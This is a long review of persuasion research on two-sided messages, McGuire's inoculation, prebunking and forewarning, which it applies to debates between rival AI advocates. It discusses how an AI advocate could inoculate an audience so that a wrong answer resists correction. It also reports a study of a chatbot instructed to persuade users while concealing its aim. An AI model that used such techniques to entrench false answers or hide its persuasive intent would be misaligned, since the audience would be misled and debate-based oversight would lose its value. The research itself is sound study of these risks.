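The gap is also very large for this field. It corresponds to an r of at least 0.3, whereas the upper limit of O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval for two-sided against one-sided messages is 0.273. Most experiments behind that interval did not include an opponent, so the effect could be larger when an opponent replies. But a single early experiment with a result this striking probably overstates the typical effect.

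The net percentages also don't show how far each student moved. Suppose a student first guessed two years, would have said six after the two-sided programme alone, and said three after the reply. The reply undid three quarters of the change, but the student still counts as having moved towards the first speaker. The two-sided programme may have lost more of its effect than the drop from 69 to 61 per cent suggests.

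The 2 per cent is also ambiguous. Nearly everyone in that group may have gone back to their original estimate, or 35 per cent may have ended up with longer estimates than they started with and 33 per cent with shorter ones. In the second case, the reply would have divided the audience.

### Raised or refuted?

The two-sided programme seems to have been nonrefutational, in that it raised the opposing arguments without refuting them. Severin and Tankard call them "brief mentions" and describe no answers to them. Cohen likewise says further research should consider how far a speaker explicitly refutes the opposing arguments.

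The classification is imperfect, because a speaker who says that Soviet industry has grown but is still too weak to produce many bombs has partly answered the point about growth. The Army's two-sided programme had the same ambiguity, though Hilyard's *One-Sided vs. Two-Sided Messages* (1966) describes its opposing arguments as non-refuted.

The distinction matters because, in O'Keefe's review, speakers who mentioned objections without answering them lost the equivalent of about five supporters per hundred. The bomb experiment suggests that a speaker might accept this loss as protection against a reply. Suppose that mentioning objections loses five supporters per hundred if nobody replies and saves ten if an opponent does. Mentioning them is then worthwhile if the chance of a reply is greater than one in three. If it saves 59, as a very literal reading of the table would suggest, a chance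 of 8 per cent is enough. Rival AI advocates are certain to face a reply, so the loss among audiences that hear only one side is irrelevant to them.

We can't tell from this experiment whether refuting the objections would have worked better. The two-sided programme kept most of its net effect after the reply, which left little room for improvement. A stronger reply might have revealed a difference.

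### Why the two-sided programme held up

Lumsdaine and Janis explained the result by arguing that students who heard the two-sided programme had accepted the first speaker's conclusion while aware of some opposing arguments. When the second speaker brought up the uranium mines, these students had already heard about them and had a reason to discount the argument. Students who heard the one-sided programme had no such preparation. Lumsdaine and Janis called the prepared listeners "inoculated", a comparison that the psychologist William McGuire later developed into a theory.

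It must have mattered when the students first heard the opposing arguments, or from whom. According to Cohen, the reply elaborated on the opposing arguments from the two-sided programme and added some new material. By the end, both groups that heard the reply had encountered practically the same arguments on each side, yet they were 59 points apart. If the students had simply added up the arguments, the two groups should have reached similar conclusions.

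Trust could also explain this. A resident who reads the campaigner's one-sided leaflet and then learns from the taxi drivers that buses will be slower may wonder what else the campaigner left out. If the campaigner has already mentioned the slower buses, the drivers have less to expose. The soldiers in the Army experiment didn't seem to mind omissions in the openly one-sided programme, but nobody had pointed them out.

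Researchers could separate these explanations by asking listeners to rate the first speaker's honesty before and after the reply. If distrust is responsible, the ratings should fall mainly among people who heard the one-sided message. If preparation is responsible, the two-sided message should help people resist the reply even when their opinion of the speaker doesn't change.

According to Cohen, the psychologist Leon Festinger suggested that students may have discussed the subject during the week before the reply because the two-sided programme made it sound controversial. Their friends would then have supported their opinions, making them harder for the second speaker to change. If Festinger was right, the protection came from these conversations, and a two-sided message would protect people much less when they hear both speakers in one sitting, as the audience of an AI debate does. Repeating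 the experiment with the reply straight after the first programme would test whether the week's delay was necessary.

### Evidence from other experiments

By 1966, the main finding had some further support. Hilyard cites three studies, probably including the one by Lumsdaine and Janis, in which two-sided messages held up better than one-sided messages against a later counterargument. Chester Insko's 1962 experiment also followed one-sided and two-sided messages with counterarguments, but Hilyard doesn't give the studies' results separately, so it's unclear from this summary whether Insko found the same thing.

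Hilyard's own explanation came from research on learning. Animals rewarded only some of the time learn more slowly than animals rewarded for every response, but they keep responding for longer once the rewards end. Hilyard treated each sentence of a message as one learning trial, so that a one-sided message was like constant reward and a two-sided message was like occasional reward. The two-sided message should therefore persuade people less at first but have a more lasting effect.

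To test this, Hilyard gave people statements about whether to revise the abortion laws. Among those who started out neutral, 17 favourable statements changed attitudes more than a mixture of 17 favourable and 17 unfavourable ones. By a later test, attitudes had moved back significantly in the group given only favourable statements but not in the group given both kinds, as the theory predicted.

This is weak evidence that the effects of two-sided messages last longer. Each group had only 16 people, and the mixed message was twice as long as the favourable comparison message. When Hilyard used 34 favourable statements instead of 17, attitudes did not move back significantly either, so length could explain the result. The mixed message was also evenly balanced, whereas a two-sided message in the usual sense still argues for one position.

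More importantly, nobody replied to Hilyard's messages. The experiment measured how attitudes changed with time, and a message's effect can last even if an opponent's reply would undo it. Hilyard recognised this problem in the comparison with animal learning. No longer rewarding an animal is like saying nothing more on the subject, whereas an opponent's reply is more like punishing the animal.

### A recorded reply and a live opponent

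Lumsdaine and Janis used a single topic, and most students can't have known much about it or held very firm opinions on it. That may be why one programme changed so many estimates and one reply reversed the change so completely. Adults who have argued about speed limits for years would presumably change their views less in either direction, so a two-sided message would have less initial change to protect.

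The reply also mixed familiar arguments with new ones, so Lumsdaine and Janis's result does not show whether the two-sided programme protected students only against arguments they had already heard or made them more resistant to opposing arguments in general. An opponent could get round the first kind of protection, but not the second, by using different arguments. McGuire's inoculation experiments later tested the two possibilities separately.

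AI advocates may be well placed to use this kind of protection. A capable system can predict many of its rival's objections, particularly if both run on the same model, and mention them in its opening statement. But an advocate that lists a dozen objections may give its rival some it would have missed.

Every student in the reply groups heard the same recording, so the second speaker could not exploit what the first had admitted. A rival AI advocate can adapt its reply, for example by telling the audience that its opponent has just conceded that Russia has the uranium and the scientists, and asking what else a country needs. That would turn the brief mentions into evidence for the other side, and the two-sided message might then do worse than the one-sided one. But the first advocate in an AI debate may get another turn. The first speaker in the experiment did not, which may have given the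 second speaker the advantage of speaking last.

### Protection for a mistaken view

The two-sided programme protected a view that was partly wrong. The first speaker assured the students that Soviet spies were not effective, although spies had passed detailed information about the American bomb to Moscow. The second speaker said that Russia probably had the bomb already, which was at most slightly premature. The students probably heard the programmes before September 1949, when President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, because the second speaker's reply would have made little sense after that. Severin and Tankard, however, call the subject a realistic one for disagreement in the early 1950s.

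The first speaker's forecast may have been less mistaken than the argument about spies, because it was about large numbers of bombs and the programme's supporters could argue about what counts as large. The students might have predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb as well as specialists did. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict it accurately.

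The students who held on to the first speaker's view were resisting a reply that was closer to the truth about whether the bomb existed. They had no way of knowing this, and Lumsdaine and Janis's explanation doesn't require the first speaker to be right. If an AI advocate defending a wrong answer speaks first and mentions the best objections to it, the audience may be harder to correct when the rival presents those objections in full.

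## McGuire's inoculation experiments

In 1961, McGuire published the first of his experiments on protecting beliefs from later attacks. He started from a comparison with vaccines, which may contain a virus too weak to cause disease but strong enough to make the body produce antibodies against the full-strength virus. McGuire thought weakened arguments could protect a belief in the same way. People who first meet an objection in a mild form, usually with a refutation, should be better able to resist it when someone later argues it forcefully.

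### Beliefs that nobody disputes

A vaccine does the most good in a body that has never been exposed to the virus, so McGuire looked for beliefs that people had hardly ever heard anyone attack, which he called cultural truisms. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, he used four truisms about health: that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, that everyone should see a doctor once a year, that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, and that penicillin had almost always been of great benefit to mankind.

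In another paper from 1961, McGuire explained why such beliefs should be easy to attack. People tend to avoid arguments against what they believe. If they succeed, they stay very confident but never practise defending the belief. They then don't know what to say when they have to listen to a strong argument against it.

The theory also predicts that extra arguments for a truism will give little protection. Someone who has never doubted the value of brushing their teeth will find a list of reasons to do it too obvious to think about. A refuted objection should protect them better, because it will slightly shock them.

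### A defence, an attack and a questionnaire

McGuire gave 168 students at the University of Illinois passages of about 600 words to read. A supportive defence gave two reasons for a belief, so it was a one-sided message. For annual check-ups, one version gave the reasons that doctors would catch illnesses early, when they are easier to cure, and that there would be fewer epidemics. A refutational defence gave no separate reasons for the belief, but stated two objections to it, such as that check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities, and refuted them in detail. Some students read both defences, which together closely resemble a refutational two-sided message.

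The attack was another passage of the same length. It said that modern research was beginning to cast doubt on the belief and developed two objections with what looked like factual evidence.

McGuire told the students that they were trying out a test of analytic thinking for selecting senior government staff. They had five minutes per passage to underline the most important clause in each paragraph. Afterwards they rated their agreement with statements about each belief on a 15-point scale, supposedly so that McGuire could check whether their own opinions had affected their analysis. Each student took part in four conditions, one for each belief, so the same person might read a defence and an attack on one topic and only an attack on another.

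Students who had read nothing about a belief scored 12.44 on average, and those who had read only the attack scored 9.94. The table gives the averages for students who also read a defence, either before or after the attack.

| Defence | Before the attack, same objections | Before the attack, different objections | After the attack, same objections | After the attack, different objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
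| Supportive only | – | 10.54 | – | 10.42 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 | 12.31 | 9.62 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 | 12.19 | 11.66 |

McGuire's average scores across every kind of attack and both orders were 10.49 with a supportive defence, 11.03 with a refutational one and 11.67 with both defences. The supportive defence was not significantly better than no defence.

Yet when no attack followed, the supportive defence raised agreement the most, to 13.48, while the refutational defence did not raise it. An advocate who chose an opening statement for the immediate agreement it produced would therefore have picked the one that protected people least against a later attack. The bomb experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis supports a similar warning.

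### Learning an answer or becoming resistant

McGuire wrote two versions of each refutational defence and each attack, using a different pair of objections in each version. One pair of objections to annual check-ups was that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation in medicine. The other was that they would make people hypochondriac and tempt them to put off seeing a doctor until their next check-up. Students who read a refutation of the point about swamped facilities and then resist an attack based on hypochondria can't just be repeating an answer they have learned.

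In this experiment, the refutational defence on its own prevented nearly all of the damage when the attack used the objections it had refuted, but none when the attack used other objections (9.96, compared with 9.94 for no defence). Students seem to have learned only the answers to the two refuted objections.

Students who read both the supportive and the refutational defence before the attack lost only about half as much agreement as undefended students, even when the objections were new to them. Neither defence alone had this effect. McGuire proposed that the refutation made students realise their belief needed defending, and the supportive passage then gave them arguments to defend it with.

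In two earlier experiments in the series, a refutational defence alone gave a lot of protection against new objections. The attack came two days or a week later in those experiments, whereas in this one everything happened within two hours. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own supporting arguments, and that students who were given such arguments did not need the delay. He proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and later research has given it little support.

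If he was right, the difference matters for rival AI advocates, whose audience usually hears both in one sitting. An advocate that used its whole opening statement to refute objections would protect listeners only against the objections it had predicted. But most opening statements also include arguments for the advocate's own side, as the combined defence did.

The averages are not very precise, because some come from only 24 students. The gap between 12.16 and 9.96 is too large to dismiss, but the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

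### Threat and counterarguing

Researchers now usually describe McGuire's explanation in terms of two mechanisms, threat and counterarguing. Threat is a person's sense that a belief they hold is open to attack. It motivates them to counterargue, which means thinking of arguments against a message that attacks the belief. The refuted objections give them practice and material for doing this.

An explicit warning can create threat, but *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Inoculation* (2022) points out that it isn't necessary. An unexpected objection can be enough to make people feel that their belief is vulnerable.

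The evidence for threat is weak. A 2010 meta-analysis of 54 tests of inoculation, by John Banas and Stephen Rains, found no significant increase in resistance when the treatment was more threatening. Threat may still matter, since people may need only a little of it, but the finding fits poorly with a theory in which threat starts the process.

Counterarguing has better support. *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) tested whether inoculating people on one topic also protects their attitudes on others. On two of three untreated topics, inoculated people reported more threat and more counterarguing than a control group, and an attack changed their attitudes less. Counterarguing seemed to account for most of this protection. But people reported their own counterarguing, and someone who stays unconvinced for another reason will probably also report thinking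 of more objections.

Other researchers have tried making people defend a belief themselves. *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion* (Quereshi and Strauss, 1980) studied people discussing an already contested belief in groups. The results broadly favoured the idea that having to defend a belief makes it more resistant. The audience of two AI advocates usually just listens, so it may get less of this practice than people in a discussion do.

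### How well the effect has held up

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire had run with Demetrios Papageorgis. The new experiment involved 679 Dutch students and two beliefs, that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that investing in education is important. Some students read objections to the beliefs along with refutations, some read supporting arguments and some read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack.

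Agreement fell by 1.40 points on the 15-point scale among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. McGuire and Papageorgis had reported the same pattern.

The advantage is smaller in students' final beliefs. The inoculated students showed lower agreement before the attack, apparently because even refuted objections raised some doubts. After the attack they averaged 11.51, compared with 10.97 for the supportive group and 10.91 for the untreated one. Inoculated students therefore ended about 0.6 points closer to their original belief than untreated students, a little under 0.3 standard deviations. On antibiotics alone, inoculated students did not lose significantly less agreement than untreated ones.

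Fransen and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored below 10 before the attack. This may have made inoculation look more effective than it is, because it would have removed students whom the refuted objections had made doubtful. However, the three groups ended up at similar sizes.

In Banas and Rains's meta-analysis, the average effect of inoculation was about 0.42 standard deviations compared with no treatment and 0.22 compared with a supportive defence (converted from the effect sizes quoted by Fransen and colleagues). These averages include none of McGuire's own experiments, because he did not report enough statistics.

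The figure of 0.22 is the one to compare with the research on one-sided and two-sided messages, because both compare two forms of message. It corresponds to an r of about 0.11, while O'Keefe's average advantage for refutational messages, mostly measured without any opponent, was 0.08. On average, then, an opponent's attack does not seem to make refutation much more valuable, although the two reviews cover different experiments and the bomb experiment suggested a far larger benefit.

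Banas and Rains also found that inoculation protected people about equally well against the objections it had refuted and different ones. This contradicts McGuire's result for the refutational defence alone but fits his result for the combined defence. Many later treatments probably included some supporting material too. They did not find the pattern McGuire had predicted, in which resistance first grows and then fades over time.

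### From particular arguments to general techniques

McGuire's method works on one topic at a time and requires knowing the opposing arguments in advance. Misinformation researchers have tried to avoid these limits by teaching people to recognise common manipulation techniques before they encounter them, an approach known as prebunking. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players practise these techniques by writing misleading news.

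The largest trial ran on YouTube in 2022. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes how researchers bought advertising slots for 90-second videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language, scapegoating and false choices. About 5.4 million users saw the videos, at roughly five cents a view, and those who watched became better at identifying manipulative content.

People who can recognise a technique may still not know whether a claim is true, and may not act differently. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, notes that few other field studies exist and that none has measured whether people share less misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies,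 found that inoculation makes misinformation seem less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information slightly more credible (by 0.20), but has no significant effect on people's intention to share misinformation.

Fransen and colleagues argue that classic inoculation strengthens a particular belief, while prebunking lessons about manipulation techniques teach people to distrust certain kinds of message. Someone can notice that a message is manipulative and still be influenced by it.

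### Better judgement or more suspicion

People can catch more false headlines either by getting better at telling true from false or by calling more headlines false in general. In signal detection theory, the first ability is called discrimination. The second is a change in response bias, the general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

Suppose someone judges 100 true and 100 false headlines before and after training. The numbers are invented, but the last row follows from the theory if the person's bias changes while their discrimination stays the same.

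| | True headlines accepted | False headlines rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 60 | 70% |
| After, with better discrimination | 80 | 73 | 76.5% |
| After, with more suspicion only | 69 | 73 | 71% |

A researcher who counts only rejected falsehoods will see the same improvement in both cases, from 60 to 73. But the person who has only become more suspicious has also stopped believing 11 true headlines, and is barely more accurate overall than before.

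In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of the games *Go Viral!* and *Bad News*. When the true and false items were comparable, players did not become better at telling them apart. Instead, they rated all the news as more false.

More suspicion would be harmful because people often doubt too much already. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, collected 303 results from 40 countries, and in 203 of them people made more mistakes about true news than about false news.

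Researchers who had developed the games and videos replied to the critics. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of analysis the critics had used to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They concluded that both games and videos helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious in general.

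Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If their false items were unrealistically easy to spot, for example, the same flaw would affect the whole result, and more experiments of the same kind would not remove it.

Another large analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, found the opposite. It combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to judge items false, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at this, without changing how inclined they were to judge items false.

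Stafford cites Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, as independent support for the critics. That evidence is less relevant than it looks, because Hoes and colleagues studied fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, not inoculation. On the other side, the American Psychological Association suggests in its statement that some of the added suspicion may come from how the studies are designed, for instance when they show people more false items than true ones.

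Many researchers measure discrimination, or how well people tell true items from false ones, by subtracting the average rating of the false items from the average rating of the true ones. Higham and colleagues warn that this gap can grow without any improvement in judgement. If someone who used to give true headlines a 5 and false ones a 3 starts using more of the scale and gives them a 6 and a 2, the gap doubles, but the person is no better at telling them apart.

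A recent experiment avoided the problem of suspicion but produced only modest benefits. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson on 13 groups of persuasion strategies, which included a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. Some of the 749 American adults in the study received this lesson, and the rest received other instructions or none. All of them then rated true claims and false ones written by an AI. Belief in the true claims was nearly the same in every group. The lesson did not significantly widen the gap between ratings of true and false claims overall (0.23 points on a seven-point scale), but it did for claims that people found unfamiliar (0.42 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.80).

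Guo and colleagues also gave the lesson to language models acting as judges, and the reminder was important there. Without the reminder, the lesson made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at separating true claims from false ones, because it rated the true ones as less credible. With the reminder, the model did much better than with no lesson.

Lessons about techniques may help when false messages use the techniques and true ones don't, which would reconcile these results. If every false headline in an experiment is full of outrage and every true one is dry, people who have learned to distrust outrage will score well. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's finding that the benefit disappears when the true and false items are comparable fits this explanation. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the false claims came from an AI and the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so they may also have differed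 in style.

Rival AI advocates may be two copies of the same model with the same instructions about how to argue. Both will probably use the same techniques, whichever is right, so recognising a technique would do little to help the audience decide which one to believe.

General suspicion is also less dangerous for an audience judging rival AI advocates than for someone reading the news, because a judge who has to choose between two answers can't reject both. If training slightly lowers the judge's trust in both advocates by the same amount, the choice stays the same. Suspicion would matter more if listeners could remain undecided, because they might then ignore a correct advocate and return to their earlier beliefs.

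### What an AI advocate can protect

The topics people want debated are seldom truisms, and McGuire doubted that his results would apply to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to look for supporting arguments. He therefore expected a supportive defence to work better for them than it did for his students, and he expected refutation to add less. They might even avoid the refutations, because these would remind them how strong the other side's case was.

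Truisms may also be getting rarer. In a pilot test, Fransen and colleagues asked 56 students about McGuire's original beliefs, and none of the beliefs averaged the 13 out of 15 needed to count as a truism.

However, an AI debate that assigns one advocate to each side can expose a truism to attack, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth. Among McGuire's students, agreement with such beliefs fell by a fifth after they read a single page arguing against them. An audience may also take the format as a sign that experts are divided. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, articles that gave contrarians the same standing as mainstream climate scientists lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agree, though they did not significantly change people's other views on the climate.

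On many factual questions, listeners will have no opinion until the first advocate gives them one. That advocate can then inoculate them against its rival by stating the rival's main objections in a mild form and refuting them. This might work almost as well for a wrong answer as for a right one. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had written all the passages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. His defences protected, among other beliefs, the belief that everyone needs a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer recommend.

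Suppose the first advocate convinces 60 of 100 listeners, and its rival then wins back 20 of them. If inoculation halves that loss, ten more people end up with the first advocate's answer, whether or not it is correct. If the first advocate is right half the time, inoculation makes no difference to accuracy over many debates. It would help only if true answers were easier to defend in this way than false ones. That seems likely when listeners can check the refutations, but McGuire's experiments didn't test it.

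McGuire's attacks, like the recorded reply in the bomb experiment, could not respond to what the first message had said. A rival AI advocate can tell the audience that the first advocate gave a weak version of the objection, and then present a stronger one. The rival could also raise objections that the first advocate did not mention, but this would help less if the first advocate had combined refutations with supporting arguments.

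The case for inoculation is strongest when the rival will have the last word, because an advocate that gets another turn may not need it. In McGuire's experiment, defences that came after the attack worked about as well as those that came before it. The combined defence did slightly better when it came after (an average of 11.93 compared with 11.40), though the difference could be due to chance. Waiting also lets an advocate answer the objections its rival raised, without having to guess at them or risk introducing new ones.

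## Telling people in advance that an AI will argue one side

McGuire's students learned that their beliefs were open to attack and got some practice in answering the attack. Forewarning only tells people, before the message, that a speaker will try to persuade them or which side the speaker will argue, so they have to think of answers themselves. Audiences of rival AI advocates nearly always get such a warning, because the organisers have to explain that each system will argue an assigned side.

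### Listeners who prepare their answers

In two experiments published in 1977, Petty and Cacioppo told students that they would soon hear a message opposing their view on an issue that affected them, and had them write down their thoughts while they waited. The students thought of objections to the message and reasons for their own view. After hearing the message, they were about 0.75 standard deviations further from the speaker's position than students who had received neither a warning nor a message.

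That comparison comes from *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), which combined the experiments on forewarning in two meta-analyses, one of attitudes measured between the warning and the message and one of attitudes measured after the message. Positive numbers in the table mean movement towards the speaker's position.

| When researchers measured attitudes | Comparison group | Experiments | Average difference (standard deviations) |
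|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | No warning | 20 | +0.37 |
| After the message | Same message, no warning | 17 | −0.38 |
| After the message | No warning and no message | 7 | +0.21 |

People who expect to hear a persuasive message tend to shift their opinions towards it before they hear it. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose an argument agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible. The shift was large when the speaker was an expert (0.71) and absent when the speaker was a peer (−0.04, though from only three experiments). It almost disappeared when the researchers announced that they had cancelled the message. Experimenters who study AI advocates should therefore ask for people's opinions before explaining the format, because the explanation alone may change the answers.

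Once people had heard the message, the warning made them more resistant in 14 of the 17 experiments. Warned people still moved 0.21 standard deviations further towards the speaker than people who had heard nothing. Adding the warning's effect of about 0.38 suggests that an unwarned audience would have moved about 0.59, and that the warning removed nearly two thirds of this. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

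The resistance seems to depend on thinking. In six experiments that varied how much the topic affected the listeners, the warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic affected them directly and by 0.01 when it didn't. In three experiments, two of them among those six, some people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no significant effect on them.

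Wood and Quinn included only warnings about messages that opposed the listener's own view, and they left out experiments in which the message argued both sides. Their averages therefore may not apply to people who expect to hear an advocate for their own view as well as an opponent.

### Warning of intent and warning of position

Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, noted that earlier researchers had warned people either of the coming message's topic and position or of the speaker's intent to persuade. For example, "This speaker will argue for a 20-mile-an-hour limit" is a warning of position, while "This speaker wants to change your mind" is a warning of intent.

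The two main theories of forewarning disagree about what people need to be told in order to resist a message. If people resist by preparing counterarguments, they need to know the position in advance and have some time to think about it. If they resist because they dislike being pressured, which psychologists call reactance, a warning that someone will try to persuade them should be enough, even when they don't know the topic.

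In Wood and Quinn's data, the content of the warning made little difference to attitudes measured after the message. Warnings of intent reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations, warnings of topic and position by 0.42, and warnings of all three by 0.39. Wood and Quinn treat this as evidence against reactance, which predicts that warnings of intent should reduce persuasion more than the others. People who know only that someone wants to persuade them can still start counterarguing once they hear the first argument. But each average comes from three to seven experiments, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations could easily have gone undetected.

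### An AI label and a disclosed purpose

With chatbots, another option is to tell people only that they are talking to a machine. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure users know this. In the week before the rule took effect, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

The researchers recruited 1,500 UK adults and assigned each person one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep its aim secret. It behaved the same way in all three groups because the researchers' server had no information about which disclosure each participant had seen.

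| What participants saw | People | Average shift towards the proposal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| A label saying that the chatbot was an AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| The label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a reduction of more than about 2 points. The label was shown on a card for at least ten seconds and then in a banner throughout the chat, and 98 per cent of those who saw it remembered it. But they learned nothing new from it. Even in the group without a label, 98 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 per cent falsely remembered seeing a label.

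Disclosing the chatbot's aim cut the opinion shift by about half. The card for this group included the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, so it served as a warning of both intent and position. Disclosure reduced the estimated shift on all 60 issues, although the researchers had chosen issues on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive.

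People who read the disclosure reported about half a point more counterarguing on a seven-point scale. They also objected more openly in the chats, where 15.5 per cent used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with about 7 per cent in each of the other groups. They were hardly any angrier, which fits Petty and Cacioppo's account better than reactance. However, the questions about counterarguing came after the second rating, so some people who had not changed their minds may have inferred that they had been arguing back.

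The result fits less well with Wood and Quinn's finding that warnings don't work when a topic has little effect on the listener. Participants rated the importance of their issue at only about 43 out of 100 on average, yet the disclosure still worked. Importance isn't quite the same as being personally affected, and some of the policies would have affected many participants. Still, the result makes it less likely that warnings about AI advocates help only people who are greatly affected by the issue.

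It's also unclear which part of the disclosure mattered. Participants who saw no disclosure already suspected that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, averaging about 4.6 on a seven-point scale, and the disclosure raised this by only 0.6. They may have reacted more to learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, which is a reason for distrust that an openly assigned advocate wouldn't give them. If so, disclosure before an AI debate would reduce persuasion by less than half.

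### A general warning and one that names the side

A warning can also work without revealing any secret instruction. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short, general warning before a conversation. It said that language models can sound confident, make honest mistakes and present information selectively, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It did not say that anyone had done so in this case.

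In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers averaged each participant's answers to four questions and a decision about which of two charities should receive $100. People who had read the warning moved 1.8 points less towards the AI's position than people who had not. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced movement towards the AI's position by 3.2 points. The reduction was 3.5 points in a third group, which read the same warning and also learned which side the AI was instructed to argue.

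Orchinik and Rand combined the experiments and estimated that warnings reduced attitude change by 48 per cent, with an interval from 37 to 60. The reduction certainly looks real, but its size may be known less precisely than the interval implies. They also estimated that warnings reduced attitude change by an average of 2.1 points, which is only a quarter of the average change without a warning, 8.4 points. A quarter isn't a better estimate, because these averages weight the topics differently and the 8.4 is very uncertain, but the discrepancy shows that the answer depends on how one pools the results.

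People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Because the AI usually argued against the participant's initial view, this drift could look like persuasion. It probably accounts for some of the change in the unwarned group, and no warning could have prevented it. The warnings may therefore have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than the combined figure suggests. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, because both groups would have drifted in the same way.

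The two warnings worked about equally well, much as they had in Wood and Quinn's review. If naming the side adds nothing, a standard notice could protect people without anyone having to find out what a particular chatbot is trying to do. But the comparison is imprecise, because a calculation from the published test suggests the true difference could be about 3 points in either direction, nearly as large as the effect of the warnings. People also learn which side a chatbot is on from its first message or two, so a warning that names the side tells them only slightly sooner.

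### Political attitudes and factual beliefs

In the conspiracy dialogues, disclosing the intent to persuade did not detectably weaken the effect, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a reduction by half. The dialogues therefore may not contradict these results.

If the gap is real, it may arise because one set of experiments measured factual beliefs and the other measured political attitudes. Orchinik and Rand point out that their issues mostly have reasonable arguments on both sides, and expect that warnings might work differently on factual beliefs. A resident who knows that a chatbot has to argue for a lower speed limit can assume that it is leaving out good arguments against one, and can discount what it says. Someone who believes that NASA faked the moon landings has less reason to discount a chatbot's claim that a rod held up the flag, because whether the rod was there doesn't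 depend on the motives of whoever mentions it.

The wording of the warnings is at least as good an explanation. The conspiracy researchers softened theirs by calling the AI neutral, while Orchinik and Rand's participants read that such systems may be manipulative and one-sided. A fair test would give the same warning before conversations about policies and conversations about facts, with enough people to detect a one-quarter reduction.

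Warnings do not always work outside factual disputes either. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and labels on the sponsored e-books did not significantly reduce the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book. Choosing a book matters little to most people, so this result fits Wood and Quinn's finding about personal relevance.

### More discerning or only more resistant

Resisting an argument helps listeners only if the argument is bad. Suppose 50 of 100 listeners start with the right answer to a question, and an AI advocate changes ten minds. If it defends the right answer, 60 listeners end up right, and if it defends a wrong one, 40 do. A warning that halves this effect would change those totals to 55 and 45, so it would protect five listeners from a wrong advocate but also keep five from being corrected by a right one.

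| How often the advocate defends the right answer | Average accuracy without a warning | Average accuracy with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 56% | 53% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 20% of the time | 44% | 47% |

The same warning helps people when the advocate is mostly deceptive and harms them when it is mostly truthful. A warning that made people more discerning would raise accuracy in every row, because they would resist the false cases more than the true ones.

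The older research gives little sign that warned people judge arguments more carefully. If they did, a warning should protect them better against weak arguments than against strong ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant difference across 17 experiments, though that is too few to rule one out. They also conclude that warnings bias people's thinking. The students in Petty and Cacioppo's study spent their time collecting reasons for what they already believed, which helps only if those beliefs were right.

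Orchinik and Rand asked participants how much they trusted generative AI in general. The warnings lowered this trust by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance, so there is little sign that they put people off AI altogether. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still reject everything one chatbot says, including the parts that are true. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether their warning would also weaken accurate and beneficial persuasion.

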